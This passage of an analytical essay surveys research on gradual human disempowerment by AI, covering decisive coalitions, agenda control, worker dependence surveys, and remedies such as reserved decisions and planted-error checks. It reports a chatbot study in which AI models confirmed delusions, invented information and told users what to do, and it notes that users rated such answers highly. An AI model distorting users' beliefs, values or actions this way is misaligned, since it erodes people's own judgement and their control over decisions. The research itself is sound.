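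The cultural indicators include the share of popular content that people make and the number and depth of people's relationships with AI systems. These would miss a columnist who takes all her arguments from a chatbot. For the state, the proposed indicators include the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security forces, and the complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them. But laws were complicated long before AI, and a short law can let a machine decide all the details.

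Most of these figures measure how much people use AI, not how much influence they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, makes this objection and suggests interviewing the people behind the figures, testing whether they can predict what a system will do, and sending human reviewers deliberate errors to see whether they object. One reader replied that planted errors won't reveal a reviewer who sees a problem but keeps quiet because she fears liability.

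How well institutions serve people today is also disputed. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that if Kulveit and his co-authors have misjudged this, the proposals built on their judgement should be reconsidered. If Jedlička is right that gradual scenarios leave out resistance, the indicators should also include strikes, protests and new regulation.

A more direct approach is to ask whose agreement a decision needs. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) do this with "decisive coalitions", groups that can settle a matter if their members agree. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who is in them.

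Suppose a council of five decides by majority, so any three members can settle a vote. AI systems with two seats would still need a human vote to win, but with three they could decide everything without one. The voting rule and the size of the smallest winning coalition would stay the same, so people could detect the change only by checking who can form that coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux also describe what they call agenda control, a loss of human influence that would not show up in a headcount. If an AI system reduces 500 possible budgets to three, five human councillors may vote freely and still have little influence over the result.

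For individuals, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for someone who takes advice from an oracle:

loss = what she could attain alone − what she attains on average with the advice.

Both terms use the aims she had at the start. One part of the index is the decline in what she could still secure by her own choices. Good advice counts as a credit, so an adviser that helps her today can hide that she could no longer manage without it. The model leaves out changes in what she wants. The index would also be hard to apply outside the model, because nobody can observe how the same person would have done alone.

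### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The largest body of evidence on individuals comes from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, analyses 1.5 million conversations with its Claude chatbot between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

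Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It could press her to rank economic needs above nature, though that isn't her own view, which distorts her values. Or she could ask it to write her public comment and submit one that misstates her position.

The researchers could rarely see what people really valued or did next, so they mainly measured the potential for distortion. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". The rates of "severe" ratings below come from *Disempowerment patterns*, Anthropic's summary of the study.

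| What could be distorted | A severe case | How often | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Values | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes moderate cases, so one of its rates is higher than the severe rate beside it. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of conversations about software.

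In some of these conversations, users came close to simply obeying the AI. They asked it for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them, then came back for the next one. Some later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". The AI seldom had to pressure them. They asked what to do, and it told them instead of asking what they wanted.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user's values or actions had actually been distorted, but above average when a user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user still believed it. Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but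 the researchers can't tell whether the chatbot, its users or the choice of what to rate had changed.

The severe rates are less certain than they look. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If the AI wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases in the first row. The rates in the last column are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

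The study also covers one company's customers, and the company did the measuring itself. It looked at single conversations, so it can't show whether anyone became more dependent over a year. It provides little evidence about influence over institutions, because a person can see her situation clearly, act on her own values and still have no say in how her city is run. It doesn't count deference or lost skill as disempowering in themselves, which is reasonable for a study of individual situations but leaves out much of the worry about AI systems checking information for people.

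### What workers say about depending on AI

Researchers can ask about dependence more directly in surveys. A 2026 survey covered 299 employees of British organisations that had formally introduced AI tools. Most said they felt confident in AI output after a brief review. Daily users were the most likely to say this, and also the most likely to say that they deferred to the AI and found tasks hard to do alone. But the survey did not test anyone's ability, and it was conducted only once. Respondents also decided for themselves what "brief" meant, and a brief review may be enough for a routine email.

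Larger surveys have the same weakness. In Henley Business School's *AI attitudes*, 42% of 2,900 British workers worried about depending on AI tools. ITPro's *Are AI tools making us less intelligent?* reports that 30% of employees in a survey by the software company GoTo felt they couldn't function without AI. These figures show that many people are uneasy, but an employer would learn more by giving the same staff a few tasks without AI every six months and comparing the results.

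### Practice, and answering first

Such tests would also give staff some practice. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations find out whether they could return decisions to people, which means keeping the expertise to make them. Regular work without AI is the obvious way to keep that expertise, but the evidence for it is mixed. The doctors in the Polish study worked without AI on some days, and on those days they found fewer adenomas than they had before they started using it. If that fall was a real loss of skill, simply alternating between work with and without AI isn't enough. Professional Go players did improve after machines overtook them, but they studied hard and had to play official games without AI.

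The drawbacks of practice cases are modest if the machine checks them afterwards. Suppose staff who are right 80% of the time handle 5% of the claims, and the machine, which is right 99% of the time, handles the rest. Without the check, overall accuracy falls by about one percentage point. With it, most of what is lost is time. But practice preserves only the ability to decide, and that skill gives officials no extra influence if nobody has to consult them.

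Another remedy is an interface that asks for the user's own judgement before showing the AI's verdict. This gives her practice and keeps her first answer independent of the AI. The people who improved at communicating with empathy also made their own attempt before the AI judged it.

Answering first doesn't prevent over-reliance, though. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells answered before they saw the AI's estimate, and they still abandoned correct judgements slightly more often than they corrected wrong ones. Having their first answers let the researchers count both kinds of change. An employer who did the same would know how often the AI changed people's minds, and in which direction. But busy staff may type any answer to get to the AI's verdict.

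AI companies could also change how their chatbots respond. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that chatbots occasionally check in with users about how they are relying on the system, and that training reward what is good for users in the long run. Companies commonly train chatbots with a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues used one to choose among as many as 32 answers to each of 360 invented requests. This didn't much change how often the answers were disempowering, so ordinary training may not solve the problem. The study didn't test the proposed changes, and the ratings suggest that users may prefer a rival chatbot that tells them what to do.

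### Delegates, limits and reserved decisions

The other remedies are about institutions. Kulveit and his co-authors divide theirs into limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence and aligning whole systems.

The paper's most novel idea for strengthening people's influence is an AI delegate that argues for one person's interests. A tenant can't read every planning proposal in her city, but her delegate could, and it could object within minutes to the ones that would harm her. The paper offers no evidence that this would work. The delegate might misjudge what she wants, or learn her preferences from choices it had recommended. She could test it by answering a random sample of questions herself before seeing its answers. A more basic problem is that the council can ignore even a perfectly faithful delegate if it no longer depends on tenants.

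Other proposals in this group include faster and more representative democratic procedures, a requirement that people be able to understand what AI systems produce, and markets for betting on what a policy would do if adopted. More direct control wouldn't always help because, according to the paper, a direct democracy might be more vulnerable to a culture that had already drifted away from people's interests.

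To limit AI's influence, governments could restrict what AI systems may own or decide, and tax the revenue they generate to pay for human participation. They could also reserve some decisions for people. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. For example, a city might require three human councillors to agree before any fire station closes. The law would then give people a veto that they once had because the city needed them. Juries are slow and sometimes wrong, but they show that a society can keep a decision in ordinary people's hands.

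A decision reserved for councillors can still become a formality if they approve whatever the machine proposes. Reserving a few decisions that depend on values, with enough time for each, would probably protect more influence than requiring councillors to sign off on thousands of decisions. Kulveit and his co-authors expect limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more benefit people forgo by keeping a limit, the stronger the incentive to evade it.

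Aligning whole systems is the most ambitious category and the least developed. It means working out how an economy or state full of capable machines could keep serving people. According to the paper, nobody has a convincing picture of this or a plausible plan for getting there. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* is more pessimistic about ordinary reforms, arguing that better-directed attention and procedures for contesting decisions would not be enough to stop institutions from cutting people out.

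### What it costs to keep people involved

Nearly all of these remedies take people's time, and some reduce accuracy. Kulveit and his co-authors expect companies that require strict human oversight to lose out to those that don't.

There is already some evidence that overseeing AI takes time and tires people. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, employers in a survey by the AI company UnlikelyAI estimated that staff spend two and a half hours a week checking or redoing AI output, and only eleven minutes more than that using the tools. These figures are employers' guesses, but People Managing People's *There’s a Name for What’s Happening to Your Employees’ Judgment* describes a study in which workers who monitored AI systems reported 12% more mental fatigue than those who didn't. According to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, the researchers advised redesigning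 work so that people do less overseeing of AI agents. That may well be good for tired staff, but most of these remedies require people to do more overseeing.

A firm has a financial reason to keep human reviewers only if their checks save more than they cost. In the earlier example, 1% of verdicts were wrong, each error cost $100, and a check caught half of the errors, so a check saved 50 cents on average. A firm that pays an employee $5 for the ten minutes a check takes would drop it. If a law also made the firm pay for the harm to everyone else, and an error then cost it $2,000, a check would save $10 on average and the firm would keep the reviewer.

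But if the machine improves until only 0.1% of its verdicts are wrong, the same check saves $1 and the firm drops the reviewer again. Liability therefore protects people's role only while they catch enough errors to be worth their pay. After that, the reason to keep them is that people should have a say, and a firm can't expect its customers to pay extra for that. Agarwal and colleagues' estimates for a stronger model suggest that leaving every decision to people would also make the results less accurate.

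So what one person or firm can do alone depends mostly on who gets the benefit.

| Remedy | Smallest group that could adopt it | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the verdict | One person | Hurry |
| Regular practice without AI | One person or firm | Rivals who save the time |
| Chatbots that return questions to the user | One AI company | Users who prefer to be told |
| AI delegates | One person, if institutions will listen | Institutions that don't need her |
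| Reserved decisions | One town, for its own affairs | Competing towns, companies or states |
| Taxes and limits on AI ownership | One country | Business that moves abroad |

A student who wants to learn has her own reason to answer a question before consulting the AI. A hospital has a reason to keep its doctors in practice if the AI sometimes fails. These remedies can spread without any agreement, at least while the skills are useful.

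The safeguards in the lower half of the table mainly protect influence that people hold in common, so each firm or state is tempted to leave the burden to others. A national rule keeps firms that adopt them from being at a disadvantage to domestic competitors, but not to foreign ones. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. For armies in particular, a limit probably has to be mutual.

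Any agreement to preserve human influence would need a way to tell whether people are really deciding. An inspector can count the reviewers in a benefits office, but the count doesn't show whether they think about the cases. A regulator could send every office the same set of planted errors and publish how many the reviewers stopped. An office that had cut review time to one minute per case would then do visibly worse than one that allowed ten minutes, provided that staff felt safe reporting the errors they spotted.
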